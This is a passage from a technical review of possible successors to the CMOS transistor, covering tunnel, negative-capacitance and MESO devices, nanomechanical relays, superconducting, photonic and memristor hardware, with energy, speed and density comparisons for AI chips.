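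Measured devices are much worse at useful currents. Engineers give the current per micrometre of transistor width, and IEEE puts the minimum at 1 to 10 microamps, even for low-power circuits. The steepest reported result, about 20 millivolts per factor of ten in current, came from a junction of silicon and indium arsenide. It carried only 0.1 picoamps, at least ten million times too little, and the result rests on a few data points. A nanowire made of three compound semiconductors did better overall, reaching 48 millivolts per factor of ten at 0.067 microamps and staying below 60 up to 0.31 microamps, about a third of the low end of IEEE's range.

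Newer materials have not solved the problem. *Indium selenides for next-generation low-power computing devices* (2025) describes a tunnel transistor made of silicon and a thin layer of indium selenide. The device beats the 60-millivolt limit and carries about a million times more current when on than when off. But its on-current is only about 0.3 microamps, while good transistors made of 2D materials carry about 1,000. That would make it more than a thousand times slower, even at half the voltage.

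The current is low partly because of how the device works. When the gate acts by thinning the barrier, the current is roughly proportional to e^(−b/F), where F is the electric field at the junction and b depends on the material. The increase in field needed to raise the current another tenfold then grows with F², so the transistor switches steeply while the current is tiny and less steeply as the current rises. Researchers have tried to raise the current with materials that electrons tunnel through more easily, but those transistors also leaked more and switched less steeply.

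Switching by band overlap would avoid this trade-off if the bands had sharp edges. Optical measurements of pure gallium arsenide show an edge that would allow about 17 millivolts per factor of ten, but electrical measurements of diodes generally give more than 90. Impurities and small irregularities blur the edge, so different parts of the device turn on at different voltages. Defects also let electrons through when the transistor should be off.

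Researchers hope to get around this with cleaner materials. They could use extra gates to attract charge into the source instead of adding impurities to it, or build the junction from 2D crystals, whose surfaces ideally have no broken bonds. One tunnel transistor made of molybdenum disulfide and germanium needed about 31 millivolts per tenfold change in current, over a 10,000-fold range. However, its gate used a polymer electrolyte, which is slow because it works by moving ions. A related device, in which a graphene source filters out hot electrons before they enter a nanotube channel, needed about 40 millivolts. Both devices beat the 60-millivolt limit, but a commercial chip would also need high current and billions of nearly identical devices.

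### Negative-capacitance transistors

Part of the voltage on a transistor's gate is lost before it reaches the channel. Lee and colleagues give the standard formula for the gate voltage needed per factor of ten in current:

S = 60 mV × (1 + C_dep ÷ C_ox)

Here C_ox is the capacitance of the gate insulator, and C_dep is the capacitance between the channel and the silicon beneath it. Both are normally positive, so S cannot fall below 60 millivolts.

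Sayeef Salahuddin and Supriyo Datta proposed making C_ox negative by putting a ferroelectric layer in the gate. A ferroelectric has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. Halfway between its two stable states is an unstable range where the voltage across the material falls as its charge rises, so its capacitance is negative. An ordinary capacitor in series can hold it in this range. The channel then receives more voltage than the chip applies to the gate. If C_ox is negative and twice C_dep in magnitude, the bracket equals one half and S is 30 millivolts.

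This device needs only one new layer in an otherwise ordinary transistor, so it should carry as much current as an ordinary one. Chipmakers already use hafnium oxide as a gate insulator, and it becomes ferroelectric when they add elements such as zirconium. Researchers used such a layer to build n-type and p-type fin transistors with 30-nanometre gates, which needed less than 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. The device has also come closer to normal production than any other in this section. The manufacturer GlobalFoundries added ferroelectric layers to its 14-nanometre process and reported lower leakage and lower power use. Its test circuits, inverters connected in a ring, ran at gigahertz speeds.

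But the gain shrinks as the transistor improves. In a well-designed transistor the gate already controls the channel almost completely, so C_dep is very small. If it is 5 per cent of C_ox, an ordinary transistor needs 63 millivolts to change the current tenfold, and one with an equally large negative C_ox needs 57. IEEE calls the gain in such a transistor negligible. Fins and nanosheets were designed to improve the gate's control, so transistors with these structures would benefit least, although they have the greatest need for a lower voltage.

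One response is to also change the channel to a material in which an electric field across it can open or close the energy gap that blocks the current. Such a transistor responds to the field itself, so a ferroelectric layer that amplifies the field helps it much more than it helps an ordinary transistor. Researchers calculated that a design combining a ferroelectric with a topological insulator, a material that conducts only at its edges or surface, would cut the voltage tenfold and the switching energy eightfold. But nobody has yet demonstrated a suitable channel material in such a transistor.

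*Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor* (2026) simulates a similar design. The simulated transistor needs 25 millivolts to change its current tenfold with a 20-nanometre ferroelectric layer, and 15 with a 10-nanometre one. Measured bilayer graphene transistors with ordinary insulators need about 550. But with the thicker layer, the simulated transistor carries only 121 times as much current when on as when off, so it would leak nearly 1 per cent of its full current when idle. Cooling it to 100 kelvin raises the ratio to 390,000, but it would then no longer be a room-temperature switch.

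### How MESO works

A magnet keeps its direction without power, so a magnetic switch does not leak current when idle. But logic is hard to build from magnets, because each one has to set the direction of the next. Most early designs used electron spin, the property that makes each electron a tiny magnet, to carry the signal between switches, and this signal dies out quickly along a wire. In the spinFET, researchers have controlled spin with a gate only below 40 kelvin. At room temperature, reversing a magnet in a comparable germanium device changes the device's resistance by little more than 0.1 per cent.

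Intel's magnetoelectric spin-orbit device (MESO) avoids sending spin over a distance. *Spin-Orbit Logic with Magnetoelectric Nodes* (2015) sets out the idea, which is to turn the signal back into electric charge at each stage so that ordinary wires can carry it. The device works in three steps:

1. The input wire charges a capacitor that contains a multiferroic, usually bismuth ferrite. In this material, electric polarisation and magnetic order are linked, so a voltage that reverses one also changes the other.
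2. The multiferroic pulls on a small magnet next to it and reverses the magnet's direction, which stores the bit.
3. A supply current passes through the magnet, which aligns the electrons' spins. The electrons then enter a layer, of platinum for example, that deflects them left or right according to their spin. This produces a positive or negative voltage, which charges the input of the next device.

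*Electrical control of magnetism by electric field and current-induced torques* (2023) reports Intel's claims that the design is 10 to 30 times as efficient as CMOS and has five times its logic density. The efficiency would come mainly from running at 100 millivolts, one seventh of today's voltage, because charging a wire then takes about one forty-ninth of the energy.

MESO's density would come from majority gates, whose output matches at least two of their three inputs. Fixing one input at 0 makes the gate compute AND of the other two, and fixing it at 1 makes it compute OR. *Physics-Based Models for Magneto-Electric Spin-Orbit Logic Circuits* (2021) simulates a majority gate made from one MESO device and one transistor, while a CMOS majority gate needs more than ten transistors. MESO would still need transistors to switch its supply current on and off, and Intel has described it as an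 addition to CMOS chips.

### What the MESO prototypes achieved

Intel and its academic partners presented the first working MESO device at a conference in 2021. It combined writing and reading, but it did not demonstrate the efficiency Intel had promised based on simulations. According to VentureBeat, the read-out voltage had by then improved from 10 nanovolts to 100 microvolts, although it is unclear whether this device reached the higher figure. Even 100 microvolts is a thousandth of what the next device in a circuit would need.

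*Voltage-based magnetization switching and reading in magnetoelectric spin-orbit nanodevices* (Vaz, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by Intel and its partners, gives detailed measurements of a device made from the same materials. The team wrote to it with 2-volt pulses lasting 200 microseconds. During a pulse, 0.5 to 1 microamp leaked through the bismuth ferrite, so leakage alone wasted 200 to 400 picojoules. That is at least 2,000 times what even the CMOS gates that use the most energy need to switch, and hundreds of millions of times Intel's target of about an attojoule. Pulses of 20 nanoseconds would reduce the leakage loss to 20 to 40 femtojoules, but the device would still need a much lower voltage to reach the target.

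The magnet also often failed to switch. In a separate test of nine small magnetic discs on bismuth ferrite, three always switched, four switched partly or at random, and two never switched. In the complete device, a positive pulse worked in four of eight attempts. The read-out was also a problem, because switching the bismuth ferrite changed the resistance by about 80 milliohms even when the magnet did not change, while reversing the magnet should change it by only 5 to 10 milliohms.

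Vaz and colleagues attribute the unreliable switching to the magnetic pattern in bismuth ferrite, which rotates through a full turn about every 70 nanometres. The magnet covers several turns, so the forces on it depend on its position. They suggest growing the material as a single uniform region or removing the pattern altogether. Adding lanthanum would lower the switching voltage, and adding manganese would reduce leakage. They also argue that engineers can lower MESO's voltage without causing more errors, an advantage over magnetic devices switched by current, because a larger input does not make MESO's writing more reliable. Repeated switching also damages the boundary between the magnet and the bismuth ferrite, which limits how long the device lasts. Building the whole device from oxides might help.

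Read-out has improved since then. In *Giant spin-orbit magnetic state readout enhanced by a magnetic tunnel junction*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second magnet, separated from the first by a 1.1-nanometre layer of magnesium oxide. More current tunnels through this layer when the magnets point the same way, which amplifies the difference between 0 and 1. In *Interface and film engineering for improved spin-charge interconversion in sputtered GeTe nanodevices*, Teresi, Frottier and colleagues (2026) used germanium telluride, which is itself ferroelectric. Reversing its polarisation should reverse the output directly, without switching a magnet. Both teams tested only the read-out, and used an external magnetic field to switch the magnet.

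| Device | Output voltage | Increase needed to reach 100 mV |
|---|---|---|
| Best read-out by 2021, according to VentureBeat | 100 µV | 1,000× |
| Complete MESO device (Vaz and colleagues) | 1 µV | 100,000× |
| Earlier tantalum device, cited by Vaz and colleagues | 350 µV | 290× |
| Read-out with a second magnet (Huang and colleagues) | 1,500 µV | 67× |
| Germanium telluride at 100 microamps (Teresi and colleagues) | 2.4 µV | 42,000× |

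Huang and colleagues describe their result as about a hundredfold improvement on earlier work, but it is only about four times the tantalum figure. They obtained it with a 300-millivolt supply. If the output kept rising in proportion to the supply, reaching 100 millivolts would take 20 volts, which would defeat the purpose of a low-voltage switch. Other researchers have also narrowed the gap by lowering the voltage needed for switching, to about 150 millivolts in very thin bismuth ferrite containing lanthanum.

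Germanium telluride is further from the target, but Teresi and colleagues deposited it with industrial equipment. A thin titanium layer and better crystals raised the signal from 3 to 24 milliohms, well short of the roughly 100 ohms needed at a current of 1 milliamp. They tried to reverse the material's polarisation, but too much of the current bypassed the material. They conclude that closing the gap will require new classes of material.

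### Speed, and other magnetic designs

Even a MESO device with enough output would be slow. IEEE expects the magnet to take nanoseconds to reverse, while a 2-gigahertz processor completes a whole cycle in half a nanosecond, during which many switches act one after another. Intel proposed using MESO for AI, where many slow circuits can work in parallel and neural networks tolerate some variation between devices. Amir Khosrowshahi, an Intel vice president, told VentureBeat in 2019 that he expected AI to be an early use of such technology: "By 2025, it's going to be the biggest thing." That forecast was wrong. Working in parallel can make up for slow switches, but as with adiabatic circuits, a buyer would have to pay for more chips to do the same work.

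Other designs do without the slow magnet. In a magnetoelectric transistor, the gate contains a material such as chromium oxide, whose magnetic surface directly aligns the spins in a very thin channel. IEEE considers this the most promising magnetoelectric approach. It projects that a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, would take less than 20 picoseconds and 20 attojoules. *A Magnon-Based Electric Field Controlled Magnetoelectric Device for Energy-Efficient Logic-in-Memory* (2026) describes a device that carries the signal in magnons, which are waves of spin in a magnetic material. This device is projected to reach attojoule energies, but only with a lower switching voltage and materials that convert between spin and charge more efficiently.

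### Nanomechanical relays

A relay stops leakage in the simplest way, by leaving a gap between its contacts. In a nanomechanical relay, a voltage on the gate creates an electrostatic force that pulls a tiny beam against a contact, closing the circuit. When the voltage falls, the beam springs back. No current crosses the open gap, and the current jumps almost at once when the contacts meet.

A fourth terminal can hold the beam just short of the contact, so that a very small gate voltage closes it. With this method, relays driven by a piezoelectric layer, which changes shape under a voltage, switched at 10 millivolts. Their current changed tenfold for every 0.013 millivolts of gate voltage, a far steeper response than any transistor's. They used 23 attojoules per cycle, about a quarter of the energy of the most efficient CMOS gates. Other relays have performed the logic operations AND, OR and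 XOR at less than 50 millivolts.

The main weakness of relays is that their beams take much longer to move than a transistor takes to charge. In CMOS, a signal passes through many gates in sequence, and if each were a relay, the mechanical delays would add up. Designers therefore connect the contacts of many relays in series and move all the beams at the same time, so a whole operation takes only one mechanical delay. IEEE reports simulations in which such circuits use less than a tenth of the energy of transistor circuits and reach gigahertz speeds.

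The contacts also wear out. Soft metals such as gold can weld together, and harder ones slowly become coated with oxide or other deposits that block the current. In a test with an unusually heavy electrical load, relays with tungsten contacts lasted a billion cycles at 2.5 volts, which is one second of use for a relay that switches a billion times a second. Engineers project more than 10¹⁶ cycles at less than 1 volt with a lighter load. The same relay would reach 10¹⁶ cycles in about four months, or in just over three years if it switched in only one clock cycle out of ten. A slower relay would last longer but do less computing each second.

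Ruthenium contacts and airtight packaging might keep the resistance low, and a water-repellent coating makes the contacts less likely to stick. The sticking force also sets the relay's minimum voltage, because the beam has to be stiff enough to pull itself free. At temperatures down to 4 kelvin, where the contacts stick less and do not oxidise, relays have worked at 25 millivolts for more than 100 million cycles.

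As of 2023, IEEE thought relays had the best prospects in small low-power devices, especially where heat or radiation would damage transistors. It also saw a use for them alongside transistors on ordinary chips. Researchers have made reprogrammable relays in the wiring layers of a standard 16-nanometre process, with air gaps as small as 32 nanometres. Such relays can store settings or reroute connections, tasks that require little switching and little speed.

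## Could superconducting, optical or resistive devices replace it for AI?

None of these devices is ready to replace the transistor in AI chips. Superconducting circuits can perform any logical operation, but they have to stay near absolute zero and lack dense memory that works at that temperature. Optical processors and resistive memories mainly multiply matrices and leave most other work to transistors. Both have run trained models, but there is little evidence that either could train a large one.

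Most of a neural network's operations are matrix multiplication, so new devices that took over this task would still be valuable. IEEE expects new devices to serve first as specialised cores alongside CMOS, and treats a general replacement as a longer-term goal.

### How a Josephson junction switches

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Their electrons form pairs, called Cooper pairs, that move without losing energy. A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by a barrier about a nanometre thick, through which the pairs can tunnel. No voltage appears across the junction until the current exceeds a critical value. This critical current depends exponentially on the barrier's thickness, so a variation of 0.1 nanometres changes it by a few per cent, according to Dataweek's *Material challenges for superconducting quantum chips* (2026).

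The usual way to build logic from these junctions relies on the fact that a superconducting loop can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of a fixed amount, the flux quantum:

Φ₀ = h ÷ 2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds

where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of one electron. When a signal pushes the current in a junction above the critical value, one quantum of flux crosses the junction. The change in flux produces a voltage pulse, and the pulse's voltage multiplied by its duration always comes to one flux quantum. A typical pulse has a height of about 1 millivolt and lasts about 2 picoseconds. A pulse stands for 1 and no pulse for 0. Because every pulse carries the same amount of flux, each junction also restores a weakened signal.

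A Josephson junction uses energy each time it switches, roughly equal to its critical current multiplied by the flux quantum, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at 0.1 milliamps. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) gives a typical value of 10⁻¹⁹ joules and clock speeds of tens to hundreds of gigahertz. Even the most efficient CMOS gates use about a thousand times as much energy. But shrinking the junctions would not save energy as it did with transistors, because the critical current has to be large enough to keep thermal noise from triggering them.

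### What cooling costs

Superconducting logic normally runs at about 4 kelvin. An ideal refrigerator that removes heat at this temperature and releases it at 300 kelvin needs

(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules of work

for each joule it removes. Each watt that the chip uses therefore costs at least 75 watts in total. Real refrigerators need several times as much. If one needs five times the ideal work, each watt on the chip costs about 370.

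Even then, a single junction uses only about 0.04 femtojoules (fJ) per switching event, less than the best CMOS gates. But arithmetic takes many junctions. In *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) at imec describe a unit of about 8,000 junctions that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. If every junction switches once, the unit uses 0.8 fJ for these two operations:

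| | Energy per 16-bit operation (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Superconducting unit, without cooling | 0.4 |
| With an ideal refrigerator | 30 |
| With a refrigerator that needs five times the ideal work | 150 |
| CMOS, according to Ho and colleagues | about 150 |

On these assumptions, superconducting arithmetic with a realistic refrigerator saves no energy over CMOS, but it uses a tenth as much if only a tenth of the junctions switch in each operation. Some designs also lose energy in delivering power to the junctions. Mustafa and Köse mention an 8-bit superconducting processor that runs at 57.2 gigahertz on 11.2 milliwatts, or about 200 fJ per clock cycle. Cooling it with an ideal refrigerator would raise the total to 15,000 fJ.

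Saving energy in the wires is a better argument for superconductors. An ordinary chip probably uses at least half of its energy to charge its wires, while a pulse travels along a superconducting wire with almost no loss. Kundu and colleagues cite work in which superconducting communication was 10,000 times as energy-efficient as communication in ordinary chips, before counting the energy used for cooling. Cooling multiplies the energy use by 370, so superconducting communication would still be about 27 times as efficient.

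Snowcap Compute, a company that came out of imec's research, claims its chips will do about 25 times as much work per watt as today's best chips, including the energy for cooling (The Star, *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*, 2025). Kundu and colleagues say superconducting chips could run about 20 times as fast as CMOS on a hundredth of the power, which would make them 2,000 times as efficient before cooling. An ideal refrigerator would reduce this advantage to 27 times, and one that needs five times the ideal work would reduce it to about 5 times. To meet its claim, Snowcap would therefore need either nearly perfect refrigeration or better chips than those figures describe.

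### Density and cold memory

Josephson junctions are much larger than transistors. Kundu and colleagues compare imec's superconducting process with 5-nanometre CMOS:

| | 5-nanometre CMOS | imec's superconducting process |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 2 GHz | 30 GHz |
| Switches per square millimetre | 170 million | 4 million |
| Voltage | 0.7 V | 0.001 V |
| Area of an on-chip memory cell | 0.021 µm² | 1.86 µm² |

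Multiplying density by frequency gives the maximum number of switching events per second in a given area. The superconducting chip reaches only about a third of the CMOS figure, although its clock is 15 times as fast. A CMOS chip cannot reach its maximum, because it would overheat if every transistor switched in every cycle.

Superconducting circuits could still become denser. Imec replaced the usual niobium with niobium titanium nitride, which withstands 420 °C during manufacturing, compared with 200 °C for niobium, and can form wires as narrow as 50 nanometres. Imec makes junctions 210 to 500 nanometres wide without EUV machines, and their width varies by less than 2 per cent across a 300-millimetre wafer.

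Memory is a harder problem. Each superconducting memory cell needs eight junctions and takes up 89 times the area of a CMOS cell. One square centimetre of this memory holds 4 megabytes, so the H100's 50-megabyte cache would need 12.5 square centimetres, more than the whole H100 chip. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would fill about 50 wafers.

Designers therefore have to combine superconducting processors with semiconductor memory, but the processors' 1-millivolt pulses are too weak to control a transistor. One common amplifier, the Suzuki stack, uses 16 junctions to produce about 45 millivolts, and a semiconductor amplifier must then raise this to CMOS levels. The stack works at only a few gigahertz. Researchers have demonstrated a memory at 4 kelvin that combines the two technologies, but it runs at 1 gigahertz, far slower than the processors that would use it.

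In imec's design, the main memory is DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, cooled to 77 kelvin and connected to the processors by a glass bridge. Kundu and colleagues calculated that 64 superconducting processors would train a model 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s, and run a finished model 9 to 11 times as fast.

These results depend heavily on memory bandwidth. In the calculation, each processor has 16 terabytes per second, but the baseline design provides 0.47. An H100 has 3.35. For a model with 405 billion weights, Kundu and colleagues found that a response would take 8.8 seconds at 0.5 terabytes per second and 0.52 seconds at 32. With the baseline memory, the superconducting system would probably run the model more slowly than the H100s.

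The processor's assumed peak, 2.45 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, is also no higher than that of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. The paper gives the processor more than 400,000 arithmetic units, which would need over 3 billion junctions, but a chip of the stated size and density would hold fewer than 600 million. About 70,000 units would fit, and about 50,000 would be enough to reach the stated peak. The paper does not calculate the power needed for cooling.

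Existing superconducting chips do much smaller jobs. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that a chip from the company Great Sky analysed recorded data from a fusion experiment at a million samples per second. The team plans to show a neural network ten times larger in early 2027. SEEQC uses superconducting logic to control a five-qubit quantum processor, which has to be cold anyway. Snowcap planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and complete systems later.

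On this evidence, superconducting logic is not yet usable for training or running large models. It would replace the transistors in the arithmetic units but would still need transistors for memory. Mustafa and Köse do not expect it to replace CMOS completely.

### Why an optical transistor is so hard to build

A true optical replacement for the transistor would use one beam of light to switch another. Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, and they affect each other only inside a material whose properties change with the brightness of the light. This effect is weak in most materials, so the switch needs either very bright light or a long path through the material. Its output must also be bright enough to control several other switches.

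The wavelength of light limits how small an optical switch can be. Optical chips commonly use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres, which shrinks to about 0.43 micrometres inside silicon. If an ordinary silicon light guide is much narrower than half of that, the light spreads out. A square 0.43 micrometres wide has about 30 times the area of imec's basic unit for N2 logic, and practical devices are far larger. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that, according to the head of the optical chip company Neurophos, standard silicon modulators, which adjust the brightness of light, are about 2 millimetres long.

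### Multiplying with light

Today's optical processors for AI avoid this problem by using light for analogue arithmetic instead of logic. They represent a number as a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a beam. To multiply 0.6 by 0.5, the processor sends a beam at 60 per cent of full brightness through a modulator that lets half the light pass, and 30 per cent comes out. A detector that receives many beams adds up their light. A grid of modulators can therefore multiply a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix in a single pass of light.

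The rest of the computer is electronic and digital, so every input and output needs a conversion. A digital-to-analogue converter turns each input into a voltage, which sets the brightness of a beam. At the output, a detector turns the light into a current and an analogue-to-digital converter measures it. These conversions use most of the energy, because multiplying with light uses almost none.

A larger matrix reduces this overhead per multiplication. Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix takes n² multiplications but only about 2n conversions, or about n ÷ 2 multiplications per conversion. But larger matrices need more modulators, which take up a lot of space.

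Higher precision also takes more energy. Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so a detector that should receive N photons typically receives about √N more or fewer. To tell 2ᵇ levels of brightness apart, it needs roughly 4ᵇ photons, so each extra bit takes four times as much light. An infrared photon carries about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. For 8 bits, a detector needs about 65,000 photons, or 8 fJ, which is very little when shared among 128 products. For 16 bits, it needs about 550,000 fJ, or 4,300 fJ per product, far more than the 150 fJ of a digital operation.

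Designers can work around this limit by splitting long numbers into short pieces. *LightMat-HP* (Gong, 2026) proposes multiplying the pieces with light and adding the results digitally. With two pieces per number, each product takes four optical multiplications, and the extra electronics reduce the saving.

### What photonic processors have achieved

In April 2025, the US companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence each described a working photonic processor in *Nature*. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reports that such processors could soon solve certain practical problems faster and with less energy than conventional computers. Lightmatter's measurements do not yet show an energy saving for AI in general.

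Lightmatter's processor has four optical cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix. The numbers are in a 16-bit block format, in which a group of numbers shares one scale factor. According to Physics World, the processor does 65.5 trillion operations per second and uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 8.2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about 60 per cent of the H100's peak efficiency for 16-bit numbers. Blackwell Ultra is two to three times as efficient as Lightmatter's processor.

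Each core occupies about 350 square millimetres, or 0.021 square millimetres per matrix element. At Blackwell's density, the space for one element would hold about 2.8 million transistors, and a digital 4-bit multiplier needs only about 300. The optical elements would have to run thousands of times as fast as the digital ones to compensate. But each does only about a billion operations per second, because the surrounding electronics are much slower than light.

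Nature Asia (2025) reports that the processor matched the accuracy of electronic processors on BERT, a language model, and ResNet, which classifies images. The processor also generated Shakespeare-like text and played Atari games. Both companies' teams say their systems are scalable but need further optimisation.

Later designs have higher reported speeds. Zhou (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, reports more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, about half the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. In a homodyne design, the amplitudes of two light beams represent the numbers to be multiplied, and a detector where the beams meet produces a signal proportional to the product of the amplitudes. Both numbers can change with every multiplication, as training requires, whereas a grid of fixed modulators has to be reset for new weights. Zhou sees a route to large-scale training,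 but fast matrix multiplication does not show that the system could train a large model.

Neurophos is trying to solve the density problem with modulators that it says are about 10,000 times smaller than standard ones. A million of them would fit in 25 square millimetres and run at 56 gigahertz. The company projects that its first product will do 4.7 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per second on 1 to 2 kilowatts. The product would then be at least 15 times as energy-efficient as Blackwell Ultra, but would reach only 5 to 10 per cent of the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS.

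These figures are projections, not measurements, and they are not quite consistent with each other. A million modulators, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, would perform only 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, a quarter of the projected total. Jacobs reports that only one such core fits on a die, and the product's two-die design would at most double that rate. The electronics would also have to handle more than 100 trillion inputs and outputs per second for each core.

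Two other companies have run language models on partly optical systems. Lumai, a British company, uses light for the main calculations in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and digital electronics for everything else. It says its system uses up to 90 per cent less energy than conventional ones, but has not published technical details, according to ServerNews' *Lumai анонсировала «оптические» ИИ-серверы Iris с фотонными ускорителями инференса*.

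In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT combined its optical processor with an AMD graphics processor to run a language model. The optical processor used light to perform a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, in place of part of the model's attention mechanism (which relates each word to the others). *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) points out that Q.ANT gave no figures comparing its speed or energy use with ordinary hardware. ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ* reports that Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027 and presents its processors as additions to graphics processors.

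Photonic processors can already do some inference, though no independent measurement shows that they do it more efficiently than the best electronic chips. They work alongside transistors. Neurophos wants to start with the phase in which a language model reads its prompt, because the model can then process many tokens together and memory matters less. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft machine intended for both inference and optimisation problems. Light may be useful sooner for carrying data between chips. In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter describes its photonic processor as a look ahead and says it is now working on connecting millions of chips.

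### How a memristor crossbar multiplies

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance changes under a large enough voltage. It keeps its new resistance without power, so it can store a number. Applying a smaller voltage reads the number without changing it.

In a crossbar, one set of parallel wires runs across another, with a memristor at each crossing. The memristors hold the weights of a neural network as conductances, the inverse of resistance, and the inputs are voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its conductance multiplied by the voltage on its row. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column add up. The current at the end of column j is therefore

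Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

For example, if two memristors in a column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and their rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the currents are 1 and 4 microamps, which add up to 5 microamps in the column. All the columns add their currents at the same time. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers commonly use a pair of memristors for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

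The main benefit is that the weights never have to move. Reading an 8-bit weight from ordinary memory takes about 40,000 fJ. A memristor with a conductance of 10 microsiemens uses 1 fJ when 0.1 volts is applied for 10 nanoseconds, or 2 fJ for a pair. But a digital chip that shares each reading among 300 users needs only about 130 fJ per user. The crossbar has to repeat its calculation for each user, so its advantage is largest when few people use a model at once.

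### Converters, noise and drift

Like optical processors, memristor crossbars need converters at their inputs and outputs. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of one well-known design, which found that the supporting circuits used about half of the energy and a third of the area, and that the analogue-to-digital converters were the largest item. When noise limits a converter's precision, each extra bit roughly quadruples the power it uses.

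A column adds up many values, so its output can need more precision than a single memristor has. With 32 levels per memristor and 256 rows, the output has up to 32 × 256 = 8,192 levels, or 13 bits. By the rule above, a 13-bit converter uses about a thousand times as much power as an 8-bit one.

Designers may not need all 13 bits, because errors in the memristors already obscure the smallest differences. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) argue that 4 to 8 bits are enough for crossbars that solve matrix equations. But they warn that neural networks with many layers face an "ADC wall", where conversion uses more energy and area than the analogue calculation. A chip could avoid most conversions by passing analogue signals directly from layer to layer, but errors would then build up.

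The errors arise partly because a memristor never takes on exactly the intended conductance, and two programmed the same way differ slightly. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies programming errors and converter noise as the dominant problems. Calibration helps, but tests on a real memory chip in *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (2025) showed that each converter sometimes has to be calibrated separately.

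Ulmann and colleagues say that, because of these differences, a company would have to train a network, or at least adjust it, on each system that runs it. The conductances also drift over time, so the company might have to repeat this regularly. With digital chips, it can train a network once and copy the weights exactly to thousands of chips.

### Inference before training

Inference suits crossbars best, because the weights stay the same between queries. It is also a large market. Ulmann and colleagues report that inference can account for more than 90 per cent of a widely used model's total energy and cost.

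Existing memristor chips are too small for large models. *Positional Encoding in the Context of Memristor-Based Analog Computation* (2026) notes that most experiments use small networks that recognise handwritten digits, simple images or single spoken words. The paper's own speech recogniser is larger, but it runs on simulated memristors. With two memristors per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need about two million 256-by-256 crossbars.

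Language models also multiply by numbers that are not fixed, because the data stored for attention grows with every token. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a proposal for a chip that nobody has yet built, suggests handling these multiplications with a small digital unit or writing the data to a temporary crossbar. Frequent writing uses a lot of energy and wears out memristors, so the digital unit seems safer.

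Training is harder because it changes the weights repeatedly, and a pulse that raises a memristor's conductance may change it by a different amount than one that lowers it. The standard training method, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing error signals backwards through the network. In analogue hardware this takes extra circuits, and small mismatches between them distort the result. Digital circuits could do this part accurately, but they would need converters between every pair of layers.

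One alternative, equilibrium propagation, uses the circuit to calculate the corrections. The network first settles into a stable state for a given input. The trainer then nudges the outputs towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its memristor in the two states, so no error signals have to travel through the network. Faults in individual devices matter less because the same circuit produces both measurements. The memristors must still withstand repeated rewriting, and current chips are too small to test the method on a large language model.

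A crossbar could also speed up training on a digital computer. If amplifiers feed its outputs back to its inputs, it settles directly on the solution to a set of linear equations. Researchers have used such circuits for training methods that use how quickly the error's slope changes. These methods normally require a lot of computation with matrices. Ulmann and colleagues report that the circuits made training much faster than purely digital methods. But small errors in the conductances can cause large errors in the solution, and a large matrix has to be split across many crossbars.

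## How do the candidates compare with the transistor when tested alike?

When researchers compared the candidates under the same rules, few beat the ordinary transistor on speed and energy combined. Tunnel transistors did best, with a projected advantage of about two- to fourfold, but that projection assumed currents far higher than those measured in the devices described earlier. The best magnetic devices used less energy than transistors but took more than a hundred times as long.

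A record set by a single device is a poor guide to how a computer made of such devices would perform. For example, *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors with Experiment Verification* (2026) gives simulated delays of 0.15 picoseconds for a nanotube transistor and 1.7 picoseconds for one made of molybdenum disulfide. These figures are upper bounds on performance because they leave out parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the contacts and other structures around a channel. In a real circuit, each switch must also charge a wire and the inputs of other switches, and a useful calculation passes through many switches in a row.

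### From one device to a 32-bit adder

The research groups of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative first compared their devices in 2010, but they made widely different assumptions. In 2012, Nikonov and Young therefore applied one set of rules to 15 devices: two versions of CMOS, three tunnel transistors, two other graphene devices and eight that use magnetism. They assumed that manufacturers could make all of them with the precision that the industry's roadmap then expected for 2018.

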